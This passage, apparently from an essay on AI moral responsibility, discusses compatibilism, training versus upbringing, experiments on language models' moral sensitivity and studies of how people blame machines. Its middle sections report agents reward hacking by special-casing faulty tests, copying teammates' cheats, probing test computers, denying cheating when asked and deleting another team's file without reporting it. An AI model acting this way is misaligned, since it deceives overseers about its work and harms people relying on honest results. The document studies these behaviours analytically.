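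This concession may cover more machines than he intends. To defend the responsibility of companies, Courtenage says that only total manipulation excuses an agent. Whether a machine is excused then depends on how much its design determines. One of his examples is a program that sorts faces and cannot add a category for people it likes. Developers control a language model less precisely, because they score its answers instead of writing in each of its aims. Perhaps nobody chose the crane agent's habit of putting deadlines before people. That would make the agent less like a puppet, but it would not make it free, because an accidental result of training is no more the agent's own choice than an intended one.

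### The alien and the burning orphanage

Some compatibilists deny that an agent's origins matter at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (2008), imagines two slightly different versions of a man called John in front of a burning orphanage. Both are afraid and feel they ought to help, but one runs away and the other runs in and rescues a toddler. Yudkowsky thinks that one is responsible for a cowardly choice and the other for a heroic one, even if physics determined both choices. He compares the two men to an adding machine made of Lego. Someone designed it, and each movement causes the next, but it still adds. Likewise, John's struggle with himself is part of what determines whether he saves the child, so determinism does not mean that the same thing would have happened however hard he tried to be good.

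Yudkowsky says the same about an agent that someone deliberately created. If an alien had made Lenin, knowing that he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be "exactly as much of a jerk", though the alien would be a bigger one. This would not hold if an alien mechanism had seized control of Lenin's decisions. In Yudkowsky's view, responsibility should depend only on what plays a role in the agent's brain. He would therefore hold the programmed Plum responsible. He would also have to say that Sally is as much to blame as Chuck if their minds are now alike in every way that matters, which many people will find hard to believe.

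The view implies that if a developer trains an AI system to steal, the developer's guilt need not excuse the system. But it does not imply that every system that steals is guilty. Yudkowsky does not think a mind would be responsible if it only played back a decision like a tape recorder, without weighing alternatives or duties.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to the claim that the crane agent played no part in the neighbour's death because its training determined what it did. If its calculations had gone differently, the neighbour might have lived. But the gale also plays a part when it kills the neighbour, so the answer works only if the agent weighed something that the gale did not. A sceptic can accept that it did and still deny that the agent is to blame. The Lego machine really adds, but nobody thinks it deserves praise for getting the sum right, and Yudkowsky does not show that John deserves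 praise or blame in the basic sense.

### Training and upbringing

Developers have much more control over how a model is trained than parents have over how a child turns out. Developers can test a model on thousands of tasks, change how they score its answers and go back to a saved copy if they dislike the result. Parents cannot start again with the same child. They do not choose her temperament, and her friends and teachers may influence her differently. A child can also argue with her parents, and as she grows up she gradually takes over shaping her own character. The crane agent has no comparable period, because its model stays fixed after training.

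Developers usually want a model that is useful to customers, while most parents want a good life for their child. But some parents raise a child mainly to run the family business, and an isolated sect may try to control everything its children read and hear. A developer could also let an agent go on learning, meet people with different views and revise some of its aims. Each of these would change how much control others have, and none alone would turn an upbringing into a design.

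A deeper difference might be that parents influence a child who already exists, whereas training creates the agent. But if the parents of the man on the roof had chosen his embryo because its genes made boldness more likely, few people would excuse the murder for that reason. The choice would matter more if they had known exactly what he would do, as Diana did with Ernie, but developers do not have that sort of knowledge about a language model. So an agent does not seem to be excused just because someone deliberately gave it its tendencies.

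If training and upbringing differ only in degree, the excuses they provide probably do too. People often blame a murderer somewhat less when they learn that his parents beat him and taught him to despise others. The crane agent would have a stronger claim to leniency, because its developers had more control over it and it had less chance to change. Someone who excuses the agent completely but still blames the man would have to show that the agent's training left it unable to treat the neighbour's death as a reason to stop.

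## Whether present AI agents respond to moral reasons

The crane agent is invented, so nobody can test whether its training left it able to treat a death as a reason to stop. But researchers can test real agents, and since 2025 they have run many experiments on language models and the agents built from them. The results matter most to people who think responsibility depends on recognising and acting on reasons. Someone who thinks blame requires feeling could accept every result without changing their mind about machines.

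### What a test has to change

An engineer could test whether a real crane agent stops for people by running the same job 200 times, with a man below the roof in half of the runs and a sack of sand of his size in the other half. A film of the agent stopping above a man would be weak evidence, because it might have stopped for fog. If the agent stopped 90 times for the man and 88 times for the sack, it would probably just be avoiding obstacles, but if it stopped only 10 times for the sack, the presence of a person would be making the difference. She should also change something morally irrelevant, such as the colour of the man's coat, and check that the agent behaves as before.

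The agent may say that it stopped because the man could have died, but the engineer has to test that explanation separately. If the agent swings its load over people's heads whenever someone deletes a sentence about the company's commitment to safety from the end of its instructions, its explanation would have left out part of the cause. She cannot settle the matter by asking the agent, either. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

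### Why a right answer is weak evidence

Many tests only score a model's answers to moral questions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls success on such tests moral performance, and contrasts it with moral competence, the ability to produce acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. The paper borrows the term "facsimile problem" from Haas and colleagues, who use it for the concern that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

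The problem is serious for language models because they learn from so much human writing about right and wrong. Semler discusses a study that gave several models the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to measure moral development. The person taking it reads a dilemma, says what should happen, and picks the most important considerations from a list. GPT-4 reached the highest of three levels, supposedly that of graduate students. But the theory behind the test is famous, so the model's training text probably included high-scoring answers, and the study's new dilemmas resembled well-known ones. Even if GPT-4 named the right consideration, that consideration may not have produced its verdict.

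Readers are also easily impressed by fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that human-like language is too little evidence for attributing a mental capacity to a machine, though such attributions aren't always mistaken.

### Semler's case against the systems of 2024

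In a January 2025 thesis, Semler argues that AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. Semler asks whether these systems can notice morally relevant features, treat them as moral reasons, and change their behaviour accordingly. The systems include ChatGPT and the GPT-4 model behind it, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and programs that learn by trial and reward.

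A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people in the same way it avoids chair legs, so it does not recognize them as people. Semler accepts that chatbots do better, since they often detect offensive or dangerous requests. But a system with real moral sensitivity would notice such things during any task. If a user asked Gemini for code to break into a website, Gemini would have to recognize the user's purpose even though the task was about programming.

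Semler is more doubtful that chatbots treat what they notice as moral reasons. A man might keep a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is a reason but not a moral one. Semler thinks all of ChatGPT's reasons are like this, because its developers trained it to give answers that human raters preferred. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, ChatGPT would have produced them.

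That last point is weaker than it looks, because how a model would have turned out under different training is a separate matter from how the finished model responds when the facts change. A woman whose parents taught her to be kind might have grown up cruel in another family, but she can still help a stranger because the stranger is hurt. Semler replies that children who learn from praise and scolding later become able to criticise the principles they were taught, and that systems trained on patterns and ratings do not seem able to do this.

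A system would also need to be able to act on the moral reasons it notices. Semler suggests that it might be unable to overcome the goals its training gave it, much as a person with a severe addiction cannot overcome a craving, although some people expect machines to be free of weakness of will.

Semler also denies that these systems understand morality, mostly because they reasoned badly. In one study, models' success at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. In another, models gave up correct answers when a user objected with invalid arguments. The multiplication result is out of date. The second result is more relevant to morality, because someone who understands why an act is wrong should not change their mind whenever someone objects.

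### What models notice

Newer tests measure whether models can identify morally relevant features that aren't pointed out to them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that earlier tests used ready-made scenarios with the moral features clearly marked. They assessed five abilities, including weighing the relevant features and recognising when more information is needed. In their second experiment, they hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

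*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more optimistic results than most earlier research. It has a model list the relevant features of a case, first on its own and then with distractions that shouldn't affect the answer, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier chat. It then measures how similar the two lists are in meaning. However, a model that gave the same vague list for every case would also produce matching lists, so similarity counts in a model's favour only if its lists change when the moral facts do.

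*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier researchers got poor results partly because their open-ended questions did not bring out everything the models could do. Those researchers had marked models' answers against lists of considerations that people had written. When leading models were asked to write such lists themselves, they covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human lists and included at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant ones. This is good evidence that the models can find moral considerations when asked to, but not that they weigh them well or that an agent busy with another job would look for them.

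### Paying to spare animals

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct, because it measures whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. One comparison used two nearly identical briefings, only one of which included an instruction to act morally. The instruction made a statistically clear difference in all six models that reasoned in writing before acting. *HarvestBench* concludes that the models' idea of morality covers the animals only when someone mentions morality.

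We could find out why the man kept the sexist joke to himself by seeing what he says when no women are in the room. Removing the instruction to act morally tests the agents in a similar way, and many of them did not do well without it. The agents' written reasoning also started from what "a moral agent would" do rather than from the animals. The paper takes this as a sign that the agents were trying to raise their scores.

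More charitably, the request to act morally may have made the models consider something they had overlooked, rather than try to please the user. A farmer who traps mice every week without a thought might hesitate for the same reason if someone asked him to act morally that day. The paper's checks also found no sign that the more merciful models had guessed they were secretly being scored on their treatment of animals. Still, an agent that considers a victim only when someone mentions morality would be dangerous operating a crane, since a building firm's instructions are mostly about the work and its deadlines.

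### A cheat that spreads

The largest set of experiments on how agents respond to one another's misconduct concerns computer programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, fixing each design and its predictions in writing beforehand. Vaid counts each working session of a model as one agent, and most of the agents were sessions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

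Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run some tests on its code, but one of the tests was wrong. For example, a program that should return the larger of two numbers might have a test that expects the answer 6 for the numbers 3 and 5. Correct code returns 5 and fails. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the numbers are 3 and 5. The instructions forbade this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore be honest either by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test.

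In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna. Its rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
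| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a teammate's warning | 20% |

When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. The sentence about acceptance explains part of the jump from 7% to 94%, because it was enough to make many lone agents cheat. The teammate's example also had a large effect. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1.

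These experiments meet the standard for testing a stated reason unusually well. Agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid tested this by showing other agents the same cheat with a different label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when the label was "accepted", so acceptance was one of the causes.

### Disapproval and warnings

Most of the agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. This is not good evidence that they hardly cared about disapproval, because in most of the experiments "rejected" only meant that the code had failed a faulty test, which correct code failed too.

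The AI reviewer is a better test of disapproval, because it read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 (34%) still cheated. The audit was harsher, since the record said that the cheater had been penalised, yet 68% of agents copied the cheat.

Agents responded much better to a teammate who told them what was wrong. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. These warnings worked because the record showed no approval of the cheat. Once the system had accepted it, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. They seem to have treated acceptance as settling the matter.

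People also follow bad examples. Vaid cites psychological research in which people tended to copy others, and broke rules more often after seeing signs that someone else had. Vaid's own experiments included no people, so we can't tell whether 94% is high by human standards. People are usually still to blame when they give in to a group. An accountant who pads her expenses because everyone in the office does may deserve some sympathy, but she could have listened to the colleague who told her to stop.

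The comparison with an office is imperfect because copies of one model are not like separate employees. If 94 of 100 accountants pad their expenses, 94 people have each made a choice, and the other six may be unusually honest. If 94 of 100 copies of gpt-5.6-luna cheat, the figure is closer to a measure of how often one individual would cheat in that situation.

The copies also lost the habit more easily than a person would. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the bad influence therefore came from the text of the conversation, not from the model.

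### Whether cheating rates show character

The one clear exception Vaid found was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If two colleagues behaved this differently, we would call one more honest than the other, and we may be tempted to say the same of models.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models' agents cheat during ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the cheating could harm other people. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The highest rates below also appear in *AI 作弊率测试出炉*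 (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But margins this wide could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

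Differences that come from training can still reflect character, since upbringing shapes people's characters too. The UK's AI Security Institute does attribute cheating largely to the techniques that developers use in training, and it does not infer that the models intend to deceive as people do. But asking whether a model behaves consistently in different situations is a more useful test of character than asking whether its behavior comes from training. A person who is honest only with her employer's money does not have an honest character.

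The evidence for consistency is mixed. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The setting can matter even more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of programming tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a study of older models, found that small changes in wording also affected the results, which makes such tests noisy and easy to manipulate.

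A model may also have a low rate of cheating because it cannot work out how to cheat, which would not be to its credit. Vaid thinks this is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, since it reported the fault every time. Gray Swan's average covers many situations, so it is better evidence of a general tendency than any one experiment. But a tendency to cheat or not to cheat would amount to moral character only if it were connected to why cheating is wrong.

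### Outweighed, imitated or merely obeyed

On one reading, the agents recognised the reason against cheating but gave more weight to something else, as the man on the roof gave something else more weight than his neighbour's life. This fits how gpt-5.6-luna responded to warnings, and it fits an experiment in which Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty. The note cut copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. These agents were evidently sensitive to facts that bear on whether passing the test was worth anything. It is less clear what they had to gain by cheating. Most likely, training had rewarded passing tests, and whether this gave the agents anything like a desire depends on the earlier dispute about machine intentions.

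Keshet would say instead that the agents continued patterns and never recognised a reason as a reason. Language models readily adopt methods that appear in their text, and a teammate's cheat supplied one. In Vaid's first experiment, showing a lone agent a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But copying an example cannot explain why 30 of the 68 lone agents that saw only the sentence about acceptance cheated, since they had no example to follow. A defender of Keshet could reply that they were imitating a broader pattern in human writing, where people usually do what gets their work accepted. That may be true, but human writing also contains many people who change their minds for good reasons. A model that imitated this pattern well enough would pass any test of conduct, so anyone who still denied that it responded to reasons would need an argument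 that did not depend on its behaviour.

The agents might also be following rules without understanding them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises, first with no warning about cheating and then with increasingly strict warnings. The strictest listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of it shifted from searching the internet for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. In four models, stricter wording made cheating more common. An agent that needs a list of forbidden behaviour, or looks for methods the list missed, may not understand why cheating defeats the purpose of a test. But dishonest people also look for such methods, often because they understand the rule very well, so this behaviour alone does not show whether an agent is ignorant or acting in bad faith.

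A better experiment would present a case that the wording of a rule does not cover. Suppose an AI agent that operates a crane has learned never to swing a load over a person on the pavement. If someone steps onto a balcony below the load, an agent that follows only the rule's wording will carry on, while one that grasps its purpose will stop. Researchers would need many such cases, preferably unlike anything in the training text, and would have to watch what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

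How much these results matter for blame depends on how much responsiveness to reasons blame requires. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses Fischer and Ravizza's account to argue that a weak form is enough, and that current language models arguably already show some of it. By this standard gpt-5.6-luna does fairly well, since a warning was often enough to make it follow the rule. Todd and Tognazzini would ask whether it could recognise the reason that was present when it cheated. The rule was in every agent's instructions, but an agent can have access to a rule without seeing why it matters. A rule about software tests is also a poor substitute for a human life. An agent that bends such a rule for the sake of a score might still stop its crane for a man on the pavement, and an agent that follows the rule might not, so the cheating experiments don't show how either would act when a life is at stake.

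## How people divide blame among humans, machines and nature

In experiments on how people assign blame, psychologists typically have participants read a short story in which something goes wrong, then rate how much blame each party deserves. Someone who thinks that responsibility depends on practices of blame can treat the results as describing those practices. For everyone else, the results are evidence of what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs may be false.

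### Blame when nature is involved

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) summarize the usual pattern as "Social perceivers blame people, not physics." Before people blame anyone for a broken window or a dead body, they have to establish that an agent caused it. Psychologists have found this pattern in children as young as five.

Nature can still affect how much blame a person gets. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the agent's state of mind, but that blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused the harm. Participants were more lenient towards people who tried and failed to cause harm if something else then caused it than if no harm occurred. Suppose the man on the roof throws the chimney pot at his neighbour and misses, and a moment later the gale kills the neighbour with a loose tile. Participants would presumably blame the man less than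 if his neighbour had walked home unhurt. But a regular pattern in how people blame is not always a guide to what wrongdoers deserve. The man's aim and throw are the same in both cases, and he had no influence on the gale, so it is hard to see why he would deserve less blame when it kills his neighbour.

When a deliberate act and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people usually single out the act as the cause. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, credit this observation to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, and later experiments confirmed it. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that people rated intentional and foreseeable acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events.

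The killer and the storm may still be equally responsible in the causal sense, because people may use the word "cause" partly to pick out what someone could have prevented. In experiments on such sequences, participants' preference for voluntary acts depended on how much they thought society could control each kind of cause. If that explains the preference, people should see a machine as more of a cause than a gale, because the machine's owner can switch it off.

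### Who is willing to judge a machine

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, discuss surveys by Malle, Magar and Scheutz about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike might kill a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone, depending on the version. Of the participants, 72% felt comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% about the drone.

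Those who judged the machines held them to the same norms as the pilot. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same pattern in a summary of research on life-and-death decisions. But participants did not always blame the machines and the pilot equally, and the difference depended on whether the machine or pilot launched the strike. One likely reason is that people more readily see a pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify a decision. The results exclude everyone who thought it made no sense to judge the machine, which was nearly half the sample for the drone. These surveys date from 2019 or earlier, when few people had talked to a machine that could discuss its reasons, so the percentages may be different now.

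Whether people blame machines more or less than humans depends on the case. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found further evidence that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing in this dilemma. A humanoid robot received about as much blame as a human, while more mechanical-looking robots received more.

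### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer's experiment had 513 participants in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. In a dry season many people nearby become seriously ill, while in a rainy season the water dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

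Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human and the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. But knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent did. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors did not explain, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent.

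Participants also attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether people say that a robot "knows" something as a figure of speech, so they offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information". Participants did not prefer these for the robot. This is weaker evidence of a belief in robot minds than it seems, because half of the stories stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants who agreed that the robot knew may simply have been accepting the story, as readers of a fable accept that a fox can talk.

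The most surprising result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it, so they play down the robot's guilt. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and not significant when it did not.

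A follow-up with almost the same story did not reproduce this effect. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart found no significant difference in blame between robots whose fertiliser made people ill and robots whose fertiliser did not. Unlike in the original, the robot in the follow-up is always aware of a 20% risk of pollution. Still, anyone who wants to rely on the effect should first repeat the original experiment with a larger sample.

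### More sophisticated robots

The follow-up, with 347 participants, was mainly about the robot's abilities. The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated version has all of these concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most sophisticated version also has something like emotions. It learns "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

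Although the story described all three robots as aware of the risk of pollution, participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and were much less inclined to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. They seem to have reasoned that a robot with no concept of health cannot know that it is endangering anyone's health. This reasoning is close to the view that blame requires understanding.

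Adding emotions made no significant difference to blame. This counts somewhat against the idea that people blame only what they think can feel, although participants may reasonably have doubted that a robot feels anything when its battery runs low. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* gives feeling more weight, arguing that an agent must be able to understand and value other people's feelings to grasp how its acts affect them. Carro and Lagnado report that that research found that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the humans involved less accountable.

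Kneer and Stuart also asked about the company that put Jarvis in charge. Participants thought the company's decision was less wrong and less reckless when the robot was more sophisticated. Blame seemed to follow the same pattern, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. So it is reasonable to worry that companies could escape blame by using more sophisticated machines, but this experiment gives that worry only limited support.

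Participants judged that all three robots had acted about equally wrongly. They apparently thought the simplest one had done something wrong without being much to blame, a combination that Semler also allows. But they may have been judging the use of the fertiliser rather than the robot, in which case they would probably say the same of an automatic sprinkler.

### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book based on dozens of experiments in the United States, concludes more generally that people judge machines mainly by the harm they perceive, but judge humans by the combination of harm and intention. If this is right, people judge machines somewhat as they judge storms, which they call bad only because of the damage.

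The fertiliser experiments do not fit this conclusion well, since the robot's knowledge affected blame far more than whether anyone became ill did. The book covers many more situations, so its conclusion may hold for most of them. But readers who learn what a robot knows can judge it by more than the damage. People may judge machines by outcomes mostly when they do not know what, if anything, the machine knew or intended.

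### An AI that robs banks

Carro and Lagnado ran five more recent studies about an AI agent that makes money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. In some versions a human and the AI swapped roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
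|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The AI tells the human to hack banks, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The human asks the AI for money, and the AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks the human for money, and the human decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |
| The AI decides for itself both to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI heavily when the hacking was its own idea, though less than a human who had the same idea (74 compared with 94). The difference was larger when the AI or human was following an order to hack (47 compared with 87). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. This is a sensible reason to blame the human more, provided that the AI could not refuse. But developers train many current models to refuse requests for help with crimes, and an AI that can refuse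 but obeys anyway has a weaker excuse than participants seem to have assumed.

The user still received 49 when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method. Participants may have thought the user should have supervised the AI. They may also have hesitated to put a named character near zero on a scale that let them blame everyone at once.

Another study described the same system in more detail, as a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asks only for money, this reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. When the story instead mentioned a developer that had skipped safety tests, participants again blamed the user less, but they judged the AI much as before. If the user deserves a certain amount of blame, that amount cannot depend on how many parts of the machine the story mentions.

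As Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, showing that people blame machines does not settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. They add that even a mistaken practice could come to matter morally and legally if it became widespread, which is a good reason to study it.

People may also blame machines as a group in a way they do not blame humans. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), when one AI assistant behaves immorally, people think worse of AIs in general. When a human assistant does so, they think worse of human assistants but not of all humans. Generalising in this way makes some sense for copies of a single model, which share the same tendencies, but less for systems that different companies have trained differently.

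### Mock jurors

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to divide a fixed amount of fault, as a juror might, so that no one could blame every party heavily. Each person judged two of four cases. In one, scammers use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a history of kidney problems follows an AI's weight-loss plan. In the third, an AI system leaks an unpublished manuscript, and in the fourth, an AI system deletes important business data.

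Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. Under this definition, an act counts as fault only if it shows a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The share ranged from about 10% for the weight-loss plan to 40% for the leaked manuscript. Some participants expected the AI itself to take care. One assigned it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% but said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed this.

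Most of these participants never blamed the AI, while those in the bank study blamed it heavily. The mock jurors were judging accidents rather than deliberate theft, and any fault they gave the AI left less to assign to everyone else. The legal definition may also have led them to think about people and companies. So the two studies do not show that Americans have changed their minds about machines.

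Nguyen and colleagues found little connection between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it. The fault that mock jurors assigned to the AI had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much agency they attributed to AI systems and 0.11 with how much feeling, and neither was clearly different from zero. This does not contradict Kneer and Stuart, who varied the abilities of the robot in the story, whereas the mock jurors rated the AI systems they use in daily life. Two-thirds of the jurors gave those systems the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure.

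### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The table shows three participants who had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
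| One participant, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who ended up assigning 55% of the blame to the company gave it all 15 of the AI's points. The one who ended up at 47% divided the AI's points among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had. The company had 40 of the 85 points that did not belong to the AI, and 40/85 is 47%. The third participant blamed the company less than before and the victim much more, although nothing in the story had changed.

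Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 of the cases they judged. When they divided the fault again without the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user in 71 of these cases (73%), although the company could have taken it all. That figure includes people who only kept the proportions the same. The victim or user received more than a proportional share in 26 of the 95 cases where Nguyen and colleagues could calculate this (27%). This is the better measure of a real shift in blame, but it may still be too high. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available, so some participants may just have changed their minds. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so nobody could say that part of the harm was no one's fault.

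In the last stage, some participants learned legal rules with a threshold, where a small change in fault could make a large difference to the victim's compensation. A calculator showed them the amounts. They made a small change that moved the fault across the threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without a threshold. One person lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Real jurors might behave differently, since they discuss a case together and decide what happens to actual people. The participants worked alone online, and all had at least a bachelor's degree.

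## Who answers for harm when the machine cannot

The mock jurors had to assign all of the fault, even after they learned that the AI could bear none of it. Outside an experiment, some of the fault may belong to nobody. If the crane agent is no more to blame for the neighbour's death than a gale would be, there may or may not be a person who is to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

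### Candles and lifts

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people already divide responsibility for products. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains the difference by control. Instructions, written or understood, tell the user what a product will do, so they pass control of it from the maker to the user. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn while people are using them:

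1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change the rules they act by during use, as they learn from their surroundings.
3. Neither the makers nor the users of such a machine can predict what it will do in a particular situation, so neither has enough control.
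4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
5. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so it has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

In one example, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the learning method shortens waits overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. The wait was also not a defect in the ordinary sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

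The doubtful step is the inference that makers lack control because they cannot predict a particular error. Matthias considers the reply that makers can know the odds, for instance that 97% of lifts run close to their best, and rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee against mistakes. But people are often responsible without such a guarantee. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, and we blame him because he knew the risk. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning of their dangers. If that is right, the responsibility gap includes only cases in which everyone took reasonable care.

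### The officer and the child soldier

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers to argue that armies should not use such weapons at all:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
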